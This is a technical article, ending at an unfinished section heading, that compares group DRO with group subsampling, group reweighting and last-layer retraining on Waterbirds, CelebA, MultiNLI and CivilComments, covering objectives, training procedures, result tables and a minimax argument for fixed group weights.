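# Data balancing and last-layer retraining compared with group DRO

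## Groups, worst-group accuracy and group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains classifiers on data divided into known groups. It tries to improve performance on the group where the classifier does worst, rather than average accuracy. Researchers mainly use it to counter spurious correlations, patterns that help predict the label in the training data but do not determine it. They usually compare other methods with the same aim against group DRO, and some of these methods are very simple. One kind discards or resamples training data until the groups, or only the classes, are equal in size. Another trains a network in the ordinary way and then refits its last layer on balanced data. On most of the usual benchmarks, these simple methods come close to group DRO or beat it.

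Spurious correlations occur in datasets that nobody designed to contain them. Most photographs labelled "tench" in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, show a fisherman holding the fish. Networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites both cases. In the tench photographs, the fish is the core feature, which determines the label, and the fisherman is a spurious attribute, which correlates with the label in training but does not determine it.

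### Waterbirds and the average loss

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the experimenter sets the strength of the spurious correlation. They cut birds out of photographs in CUB, a collection labelled by species, and pasted them onto scenes from another collection, Places. Seabirds and waterfowl are classed as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training data, 95% of the birds in each class appear against the matching background. The 4,795 training images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

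Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the network parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far the network's prediction is from the label. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the terms in this average. A network that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the training images (95%) correctly and misclassify only the 240 in which the background doesn't match the type of bird.

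A group is the set of examples that share one class label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, the small groups where the spurious correlation does not hold. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy among the groups. The background-only network would have a worst-group accuracy of 0%, even though its average accuracy would be 95% on test data with the same mix of groups as the training set.

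### The four standard benchmarks

Most comparisons between group DRO and simpler methods use Waterbirds and three larger datasets. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, and CivilComments contains comments from online forums. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The training counts below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023).

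| Benchmark (training examples) | Task | Spurious attribute | Training examples in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (4,795) | Landbird or waterbird | Land or water background | Landbird on land 3,498; landbird on water 184; waterbird on water 1,057; waterbird on land 56 |
| CelebA (162,770) | Blond or not blond | Gender | Non-blond women 71,629; non-blond men 66,874; blond women 22,880; blond men 1,387 |
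| MultiNLI (206,175) | Contradiction, entailment or neutral | Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction: 57,498 without negation, 11,158 with; entailment: 67,376 without, 1,521 with; neutral: 66,630 without, 1,992 with |
| CivilComments (269,038) | Toxic or not toxic | Mention of a demographic identity | Non-toxic: 148,186 without a mention, 90,337 with; toxic: 12,731 without, 17,784 with |

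Two widely read papers print the Waterbirds group counts with the class names swapped. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, and Kirichenko and colleagues both list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that its smallest group is waterbirds on land, and the counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024) agree. The error does not affect any accuracy figure, but it reverses which class is rare. The dataset also contains some wrong labels. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) note this in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* but use the uncorrected version, as is standard in the literature.

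The spurious attribute predicts the label much better in some of the four datasets than in others. On Waterbirds the background alone nearly determines the label. In CelebA 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so gender predicts the label well for men but poorly for women. In MultiNLI the attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). Pairs with a negation word are contradictions 76% of the time, against 30% for other pairs, but only 7% of the training pairs have one, so a classifier has to learn something else for the rest. The correlation is weaker still in CivilComments, where 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8% of those that do not. Under ERM, the group with the lowest accuracy in CivilComments is toxic comments that mention an identity, even though there are some 5,000 more of them than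 toxic comments without a mention.

The group counts in the validation and test sets matter as much as those in the training set for interpreting the results. Researchers hold out a validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues gave each class equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the validation and test sets, to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. The validation set therefore holds 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. They warn that a random split of real data would produce a skewed validation set, which would probably make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier. Because the mix of groups in the Waterbirds test set is artificial, they weight each group by its share of the training data when they report average accuracy.

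CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, and extra examples could not be made for it. A two-point difference between methods in worst-group accuracy on CelebA therefore comes to fewer than four photographs.

For CivilComments, the table combines eight identities (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religion) into a single yes-or-no attribute, which yields four groups. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that supplies the usual data split, keeps the identities separate and crosses each with the toxicity label, which yields 16 evaluation groups. Worst-group accuracy tends to be lower when there are more and finer groups. For group DRO, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* lists 80.4% on the four-group version, while *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026)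 lists 69.0% on the WILDS version. Training details also differ, but the choice of groups probably accounts for much of the gap. CivilComments scores from different papers are comparable only when the groups match.

### The group DRO objective

Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss over the $n_g$ training examples in group $g$. Group DRO looks for the parameters that make the largest of these averages as small as possible:

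$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

Under group DRO, the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. If the waterbirds on land have the highest average loss, the objective does not improve until that loss falls.

An equivalent form replaces the maximum over groups by a maximum over mixtures of groups. Let $q$ be a list of $m$ weights, one for each group, none of them negative and all together adding up to 1. Then

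$$\max_{g}\ L_g(\theta) = \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average of the group losses cannot exceed the largest loss, and it equals that loss when all the weight is on the worst group. For example, with group losses of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 1.5, the weighted average is at most 1.5, which it reaches at $q = (0, 0, 0, 1)$.

The mixture form explains why the method is called "distributionally robust". Each $q$ describes a possible test population with its own group proportions, so a model with a low worst-group loss has a low loss on every such population. Earlier work on distributionally robust optimization usually guarded against all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. Sagawa and colleagues object that such a set can include implausible populations and so lead to overly pessimistic models. Using groups limits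 the set to shifts that the researcher has reason to expect, but it requires a group label for every training example, though not at test time.

### One step of the algorithm

The mixture form also yields a practical training procedure. Sagawa and colleagues treat the problem as a game, updating $\theta$ to lower the weighted loss and $q$ to raise it. The weights start equal, and each step goes as follows.

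1. Pick a group $g$ at random, every group with the same probability, and draw one training example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Compute the loss on that example and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x, y))$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Move the parameters against the gradient of the loss, with the step scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g\, \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$. The constant $\eta_\theta$ is the learning rate.

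Suppose there are four groups, each with weight 0.25, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. An example with a loss of 2 multiplies its group's weight by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. After normalization, that group has weight 0.289 and each of the others has 0.237. An example with a loss of 0.1 would have raised the weight only to 0.252. A group's own losses never reduce its weight, but the weight falls when other groups have larger losses. The updates multiply over many steps, so a group's weight is proportional to the exponential of $\eta_q$ times the sum of the losses observed in it so far. A group that stays hard to fit therefore gains weight steadily, while a single high-loss example has little effect.

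The random draw in step 1 oversamples small groups even before the weights have any effect. On Waterbirds, it picks each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. Because the draw is equally likely to pick any group, the average parameter step points along the gradient of the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, as the objective requires.

In practice, networks train on minibatches, which are small sets of examples. *CTC-DRO* (2025) describes the minibatch version of group DRO. Each iteration draws a batch from the whole dataset, averages the losses within each group, updates every group's weight, and takes one gradient step on the weighted sum of the averages.

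Sagawa and colleagues saw instability in an earlier algorithm that trained only on the group with the highest loss at each step, and they attribute the improved stability of group DRO to its gradual updates of $q$. They also prove that, for losses convex in $\theta$, the error of the averaged parameters shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex in $\theta$, so support for using the algorithm on them is empirical. Its training time is within 5% of that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

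### Why group DRO needs regularization

Group DRO needed regularization as well as a good objective and a working algorithm. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ERM by fine-tuning ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI. They first trained to convergence with the usual settings, for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. They then repeated the comparison with regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. One form was an $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. The other was early stopping, after one epoch for the image networks and three for BERT. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with ERM first and group DRO second.

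| Setting (Sagawa and colleagues) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, to convergence | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With the usual settings, group DRO had the same poor worst-group test accuracy as ERM on CelebA and was hardly better on MultiNLI. The networks are overparameterized, meaning that they have enough parameters to fit every training example, and both methods reached a worst-group training accuracy of at least 99% on all three datasets. When the loss on every example is near zero, the largest group average is also near zero, so a network that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for group DRO. The networks fit the worst group in training but generalized poorly to its test examples. On CelebA, the ERM network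 classified 99.9% of its worst group correctly in training and 41.1% in the test set.

Waterbirds does not quite fit this account. Group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy there, compared with 60.0% for ERM, although both networks classified every training image correctly. Sagawa and colleagues do not address this gap when they conclude that group DRO brought no improvement in this regime. The gap must come from which of the many perfect fits each procedure found. How far group weights can influence that choice is a question for the theory of overparameterized models.

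With strong regularization, the network can no longer fit every example, and the training objective determines which ones it fits. The $\ell_2$ penalty was 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, compared with the usual 0.0001. Under this penalty, ERM fitted the majority but not the minority, even in training. Its worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Most of group DRO's accuracy carried over to the test set because the penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. A stronger penalty did not help BERT, and only early stopping helped on MultiNLI. The loss in average accuracy under early stopping was between half a point and three points.

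The widest margins in the table somewhat overstate group DRO's advantage. Early stopping reduced ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 6.7%, and no one who cared about the worst group would stop ERM there. Compared with ERM's best row, early-stopped group DRO still has large gains of 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

### Adjusting for group size

Even a regularized network generalizes less well on small groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses would therefore leave the smallest group behind at test time. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

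$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The added term is a proxy for the expected gap between training and test loss. Its form comes from statistical learning theory, where bounds on that gap typically shrink with the square root of the sample size. $C$ is a tunable constant. With $C = 2$, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the two adjusted losses are equal when the training loss on waterbirds on land is 0.23 lower. Adding such a term to ERM would have no effect on training, because in an average over all examples it would be a constant that does not depend on $\theta$.

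The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The smallest CelebA group has 1,387 members, so at the same $C$ the term varies much less between groups, and Sagawa and colleagues also found less variation in the generalization gaps there. Too large a constant does harm. On Waterbirds, $C = 4$ helped the small groups but hurt the large ones. Sagawa and colleagues picked $C$ from the whole numbers 0 to 5 by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so the correction depends on group labels there as well as in training.

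Group DRO does not need exact group labels. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues withheld gender and instead supplied whether the person wears lipstick, along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Group DRO with the strong penalty still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when given the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM. Wearing lipstick is closely related to gender, however, so the result provides little evidence about cases in which nobody suspects the spurious attribute.

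For their final comparison, they searched over penalty strengths, stopping times and group adjustments, and kept the model with the best validation result for each method. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% for ERM. Seven years later, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* listed similar image results for group DRO, 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. The original search also covered a much simpler method, which samples every group equally often and uses no adaptive weights. It finished within six points of group DRO on both image datasets.

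## Balancing the groups in the training data

The search by Sagawa and colleagues included a method that samples equally from every group, which later papers call group reweighting (RWG). An even simpler method, group subsampling (SUBG), discards training examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. Like group DRO, both methods need a group label for every training example, but unlike group DRO, they don't adjust to the losses during training.

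### How subsampling and reweighting work

SUBG, as Idrissi and colleagues define it, takes three steps.

1. Count the training examples in each group and find the smallest count, $n_{\min}$.
2. Pick $n_{\min}$ examples at random from each group, without repeats, and discard the rest.
3. Train on the remaining examples with ERM.

SUBG selects the examples once, before training, and the network is never trained on the rest. On Waterbirds, it keeps all 56 waterbirds on land and 56 birds from each of the other three groups, a total of 224 of the 4,795 images. Landbirds make up 98% of the birds on land backgrounds in the full training set but exactly half in the subsample, so the background no longer helps to predict the label. A network that used only the background would classify 50% of these 224 images correctly, compared with 95% of the full set.

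RWG keeps all the data and changes how often each example appears.

1. Give every example in group $g$ the sampling probability $1/(m\,n_g)$, where $m$ is the number of groups and $n_g$ is the size of the group.
2. Draw each minibatch with these probabilities, allowing repeats.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the average loss of the batch.

With group-balanced sampling, each group supplies an equal share of each batch on average, as in group DRO's random draw. In a Waterbirds epoch of 4,795 draws, each image of a waterbird on land appears about 21 times, while about 71% of the images of landbirds on land do not appear.

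Applying the same arithmetic to the training counts given earlier shows how severe both procedures are on the other benchmarks. The last column gives the number of times RWG draws a given example from the smallest group for each time it draws a given example from the largest.

| Benchmark | Smallest group | Examples kept by SUBG | Share kept | RWG ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land, 56 | 224 of 4,795 | 4.7% | 62.5 |
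| CelebA | Blond men, 1,387 | 5,548 of 162,770 | 3.4% | 51.6 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment with negation, 1,521 | 9,126 of 206,175 | 4.4% | 44.3 |
| CivilComments (four groups) | Toxic without a mention, 12,731 | 50,924 of 269,038 | 18.9% | 11.6 |

The objective of RWG is the plain average of the group losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m} L_g(\theta)$$

This is the weighted loss of group DRO with every weight $q_g$ fixed at $1/m$, so setting the step size $\eta_q$ to zero in the group DRO algorithm turns it into RWG, apart from a constant factor in the learning rate. With group losses of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 1.5, the RWG objective is 0.675 and the group DRO objective is 1.5. Cutting the second group's loss from 0.9 to 0.3 lowers the RWG objective to 0.525 but does not change the group DRO objective. Comparing the two methods under the same conditions measures what changing the weights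 during training adds to equal sampling.

The first such comparison favoured group DRO, but only narrowly on images. In the search by Sagawa and colleagues, RWG reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. Equal sampling alone therefore closed 24 of the 28 points between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds, and 36 of the 41 on CelebA. It lowered average accuracy by about two points on each dataset, while group DRO lowered it by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 2 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, however, RWG's worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, lower than ERM's and 13 points below group DRO's.

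Group DRO also used the adjustment for group size in that search. Without the adjustment, it had reached at most 86.0% on Waterbirds, less than RWG, but that result came from a smaller search and isn't conclusive. Still, group DRO's 3.4-point lead on Waterbirds may be due as much to the size adjustment as to the moving weights.

### The comparison by Idrissi and colleagues

Idrissi and colleagues ran SUBG, RWG, group DRO and ERM on all four benchmarks with an equal search budget for each method. They fine-tuned the same pretrained networks as in the original experiments, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. For each method on each dataset they drew 50 random combinations of settings:

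- a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-3}$;
- a weight decay (in effect, the strength of the $\ell_2$ penalty) between $10^{-4}$ and 1, in powers of ten;
- a batch size between 2 and 128 for images, or between 2 and 32 for text.

They trained each combination five times, for a total of 250 runs per method and dataset. The five runs of each combination differed in the order of the data, the random subsample and the initial last layer. Training lasted 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on each text dataset. For every method, including ERM, they chose both the combination and the epoch by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

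| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| RWG | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| SUBG | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Across the four datasets, group DRO averages 1.7 points higher than SUBG and 2.1 higher than RWG. All of that lead comes from MultiNLI, where group DRO beats SUBG by 9.1 points. On the other three datasets, SUBG averages 82.2%, while group DRO and RWG both average 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues tested whether the three methods that train on group labels differ by more than the variation between runs. They found a significant difference only on MultiNLI, which they attributed to the small share of sentence pairs that contain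 a negation word.

A test on five runs can easily miss a difference of a point or two, so the result doesn't show that the methods are equal on the other datasets. The CelebA results also can't show whether SUBG or group DRO is better, since the 1.3-point gap between them amounts to two or three test photographs.

Group DRO may also have performed below its best in this experiment. Idrissi and colleagues do not list the group-size adjustment among the settings they searched, and their group DRO scores are lower than the best ones of Sagawa and colleagues by 4.3 points on Waterbirds and 2 on CelebA. In their experiment, SUBG beats group DRO on Waterbirds and nearly matches it on CelebA, but it would trail the older scores by 2.3 and 3.3 points. Figures from different papers are a poor basis for ranking methods, as the ERM results below show, but it is still safer to conclude from the table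 that SUBG is close to group DRO than that it is better.

SUBG does surprisingly well for how little data it uses. On MultiNLI it trains on 9,126 sentence pairs and scores slightly higher than ERM does with all 206,175. On Waterbirds it reaches 89.1% with 224 images. Nobody would expect a network to learn the difference between landbirds and waterbirds from 224 images alone, so most of the ability must come from pretraining on ImageNet. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the benchmarks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data fail to make good use of it, though both could be true.

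### Training costs

SUBG trains quickly because its samples are small. The median epoch took 5 minutes with SUBG, 33 with RWG and 39 with either ERM or group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it allows a wider search over settings in the same computing time.

Minutes per epoch are an incomplete measure because the methods need very different numbers of epochs. On Waterbirds, the smallest benchmark, the best SUBG model came after about 175 epochs, the best group DRO model after 6 and the best RWG model after 3. Multiplying by the number of images per epoch gives roughly 39,000 images for SUBG, 29,000 for group DRO and 14,000 for RWG, so SUBG needed the most training of the three. On the large datasets SUBG did need less training. On CelebA, the best SUBG model had processed about 45,000 images and the best group DRO model about 2.5 million.

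On the image benchmarks, the methods that balance groups were also less sensitive to the choice of settings than ERM. Among the five best of the 50 combinations on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.4% to 85.6% for ERM and from 87.9% to 89.1% for SUBG. On CelebA, the five best combinations spanned 5.4 points for ERM, 2.7 for SUBG, 1.7 for RWG and 0.8 for group DRO. Someone who could do only a few runs would therefore lose more by using ERM than the main table suggests.

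### How well ordinary training does

The ERM score of 85.5% on Waterbirds is far higher than the scores in other papers that fine-tuned the same kind of network. Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0% with the usual settings and 63.7% for the best model in their final search. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, measured 68.8%, and Kirichenko and colleagues reported 74.9%. These ERM scores span 25.5 points, nearly as much as group DRO's original lead over ERM.

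The next table compares ERM with group DRO in each of three experiments. Each cell gives ERM's worst-group accuracy, then group DRO's, with group DRO's lead in brackets.

| Experiment | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, final search | 63.7 / 91.4 (27.7) | 47.8 / 88.9 (41.1) | 66.4 / 77.7 (11.3) |
| Izmailov and colleagues, only group DRO tuned for the worst group | 68.8 / 90.6 (21.8) | 44.0 / 90.6 (46.6) | 67.5 / 73.5 (6.0) |
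| Idrissi and colleagues, 50 settings for each method | 85.5 / 87.1 (1.6) | 79.7 / 86.9 (7.2) | 67.6 / 78.0 (10.4) |

Most of the variation on the image datasets comes from ERM. The ERM score hardly varies on MultiNLI, and on CivilComments Izmailov and colleagues report 61.0% and Idrissi and colleagues report 61.3%.

Tuning probably explains part of the spread. Izmailov and colleagues trained ERM on the image datasets with one fixed set of hyperparameters, which they did not tune for the worst group, but they ran a grid search for group DRO. Tuning for the worst group can't explain all of the spread, though, because Sagawa and colleagues also picked their 63.7% model by worst-group validation accuracy. Their final search varied the penalty and the stopping time, while Idrissi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the batch size. The best ERM model on Waterbirds used batches of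 4 images and stopped after about 257 epochs, while the best on CelebA used batches of 128, a much stronger weight decay and about 40 epochs. No single setting accounts for both results, and none of these experiments isolates the cause.

If a paper tunes its own method for the worst group and compares it with an ERM score in the 60s, part of any large gain it reports on the image benchmarks may therefore be due to the tuning. On Waterbirds, group DRO leads the best-tuned baseline by 1.6 points, less than half the standard deviation of group DRO's score. Low baselines are still in use. For example, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) lists ERM at 64.9% on Waterbirds, about 20 points below what Idrissi and colleagues obtained.

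Some of the gains remain against the stronger baseline. Group DRO still leads tuned ERM by 7 to 10 points on CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, and SUBG leads it by 6 points on CelebA and 10.5 on CivilComments. The ERM model with 85.5% also isn't the result of ordinary training, because it was chosen from 50 settings and 360 epochs with the help of group labels.

### Choosing a model without group labels

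Idrissi and colleagues measured the value of group labels in the validation set by repeating the selection with average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group test accuracy fell by 15.6 points to 57.9% for ERM, by 17.2 to 61.2% for RWG, by 14.9 to 65.6% for group DRO and by 10.4 to 68.4% for SUBG. SUBG therefore beat group DRO when the validation set had no group labels. ERM selected with group labels (73.5%) also beat group DRO trained with group labels but selected without them (65.6%). If group labels are available for only one of the two sets, these averages favour labelling the validation set. Doing so also requires fewer labels, since the usual validation sets are 2 to 10 times smaller than the training sets, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) notes. In that paper, methods designed to work without group labels in training also lost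 much of their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA when tuned for average accuracy.

In CelebA, blond men are 182 of the 19,867 validation images, so a model that misclassified all of them would lose only 0.9 points of average accuracy. Selecting models by worst-group accuracy has its own weakness, because 182 images give only a rough estimate of accuracy on this group. If a network's true accuracy on blond men is 85%, the standard error is about 2.6 points, which is larger than the gaps between the methods that train on group labels.

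There are partial substitutes for group labels in model selection. In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that selecting by the accuracy of the worst class works surprisingly well without any group labels. CelebA may show why. Blond men make up 6% of the blond class in its validation set, so misclassifying all of them lowers that class's accuracy by six points but average accuracy by only 0.9 points. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) instead splits the validation data into inferred subsets and selects by performance on the worst one. Real group labels still helped in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), where every method improved as a larger share of them became available for selection.

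### Later reruns

The independent runs by Izmailov and colleagues are less favorable to RWG. With early stopping, it reached 77.4% on Waterbirds, about ten points below the result of Idrissi and colleagues, and 83.7% on CelebA, close to theirs. On MultiNLI it scored 62.0%, below ERM, as in the original experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. The RWG runs used the same untuned settings as ERM, with a learning rate of 0.003 and a weight decay of 0.0001 on Waterbirds. The best RWG model in the wider search had used a learning rate 300 times smaller and a weight decay 10,000 times larger. So RWG has few settings to tune, but they matter a great deal, at least on Waterbirds. The lead of group DRO over RWG in these runs is weak evidence that it is the better method, because only group DRO was tuned.

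On CivilComments, Izmailov and colleagues obtained 80.4% for group DRO, while Idrissi and colleagues had obtained 69.9% in the earlier comparison. The choice of evaluation groups may again explain the difference. Izmailov and colleagues evaluated on four groups. Idrissi and colleagues mention the four groups only for training group DRO, and their score is typical of evaluation on 16 groups. If they did use 16 groups, the small advantage they found for SUBG and RWG over group DRO may hold only for those finer groups.

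Recent papers often reuse old scores instead of rerunning the methods. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), the RWG results match those of Idrissi and colleagues on all four datasets, including the standard deviations, so they are almost certainly copied. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses published scores for its baselines where they exist. *ProME* (2026), which lists both RWG and group DRO, also takes its baselines from earlier papers and warns that its table is not a controlled comparison. Because such tables reuse earlier results, agreement between them adds no evidence about how the methods rank.

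New experiments address somewhat different questions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) retrained group DRO and compared it with last-layer retraining. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) ran group DRO and resampling with three random seeds on four datasets, including CelebA and CivilComments, and varied how the data were divided into groups. Some divisions raised worst-group accuracy above the baseline and others lowered it, so both methods depend on a sensible choice of groups.

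The most informative recent test of balancing itself comes from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). SUBG both equalizes the groups and shrinks the dataset. To separate these effects, Hill and colleagues held the total amount of data constant and varied the size of the minority groups from 5% of the majority groups to equality, on all four benchmarks with three seeds each. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Equal shares are therefore the wrong target for that dataset, and the poor results of SUBG and RWG on it can't be due only to lost data or bad tuning. The paper also cites earlier work in which the best mix for MultiNLI contained more majority-group than minority-group data.

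## Group DRO as a search for group weights

If equal shares are the wrong target for MultiNLI, some other mix of groups should do better. One can view group DRO as a search for such a mix. Under certain mathematical conditions, ordinary training with the right fixed group weights yields the same model as group DRO. Using RWG amounts to guessing that the right weights are equal.

### An example with two groups

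Take a model with a single parameter $t$ and two groups whose losses are

$$L_1(t) = t^2, \qquad L_2(t) = 2(t-1)^2$$

The first loss is lowest at $t = 0$ and the second at $t = 1$. Between these points, lowering one loss raises the other, so the larger loss is smallest where the two are equal. Solving $t^2 = 2(1-t)^2$ gives the group DRO solution, $t = 0.586$, where both losses are 0.343.

If the first group has a fixed weight $q$ and the second has weight $1-q$, the weighted loss $q\,t^2 + 2(1-q)(t-1)^2$ is smallest at $t = 2(1-q)/(2-q)$. The table shows the result for four choices of $q$.

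| Weights | $t$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | Worst loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300, 0.700 | 0.824 | 0.678 | 0.062 | 0.678 | 0.247 |
| 0.500, 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.333 |
| 0.586, 0.414 | 0.586 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| 0.700, 0.300 | 0.462 | 0.213 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.323 |

Equal weights leave the first group with a loss of 0.444. The second group's loss curve is steeper, so equal weights put $t$ too close to 1. The weights (0.586, 0.414) correct for this and give the group DRO solution. ERM would find the same solution on a dataset in which 58.6% of the examples came from the first group, because the weighted loss is the average loss on that dataset.

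### Why the right weights exist for convex losses

In the last column of the table, the weighted loss peaks at the group DRO weights, and the peak equals the group DRO loss. The minimax theorem explains why. The weighted loss is $F(\theta, q) = \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, and group DRO finds the $\theta$ that minimizes the maximum of $F$ over $q$. Reversing the order means training the best model for every mix $q$ and then picking the mix whose best model has the highest loss. In general, the reversed problem can have a lower value, but the theorem guarantees that the two values are equal if the losses are continuous and convex in $\theta$ and the allowed parameters form a closed, bounded and convex set.

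Let $\theta^*$ be the group DRO solution, $q^*$ the hardest mix and $v$ the common value. Then

$$v = \max_q F(\theta^*, q)\ \ge\ F(\theta^*, q^*)\ \ge\ \min_\theta F(\theta, q^*) = v$$

Both ends are equal, so each inequality must be an equality. The second equality shows that $\theta^*$ minimizes the weighted loss with the weights fixed at $q^*$. The first shows that $q^*$ puts weight only on groups that share the highest loss, since any weight on a group with a lower loss would bring the average below the maximum. Sagawa and colleagues prove the result for general sets of test distributions, including the set of mixtures of groups.

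The result guarantees that $\theta^*$ minimizes the weighted loss, but other parameters may minimize it too. Suppose $L_1 = t$ and $L_2 = 1-t$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. Group DRO chooses $t = 0.5$. With equal weights, the weighted loss is 0.5 at every $t$, so training could stop at $t = 0$, where the second group's loss is 1. If the losses are strictly convex, the weighted loss has only one minimizer.

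In practice, $q^*$ is also unknown in advance because it depends on the solution. Sagawa and colleagues point out that finding it means solving the dual of the group DRO problem. Reweighting with $q^*$ is therefore no easier than group DRO.

### Searching by adding copies

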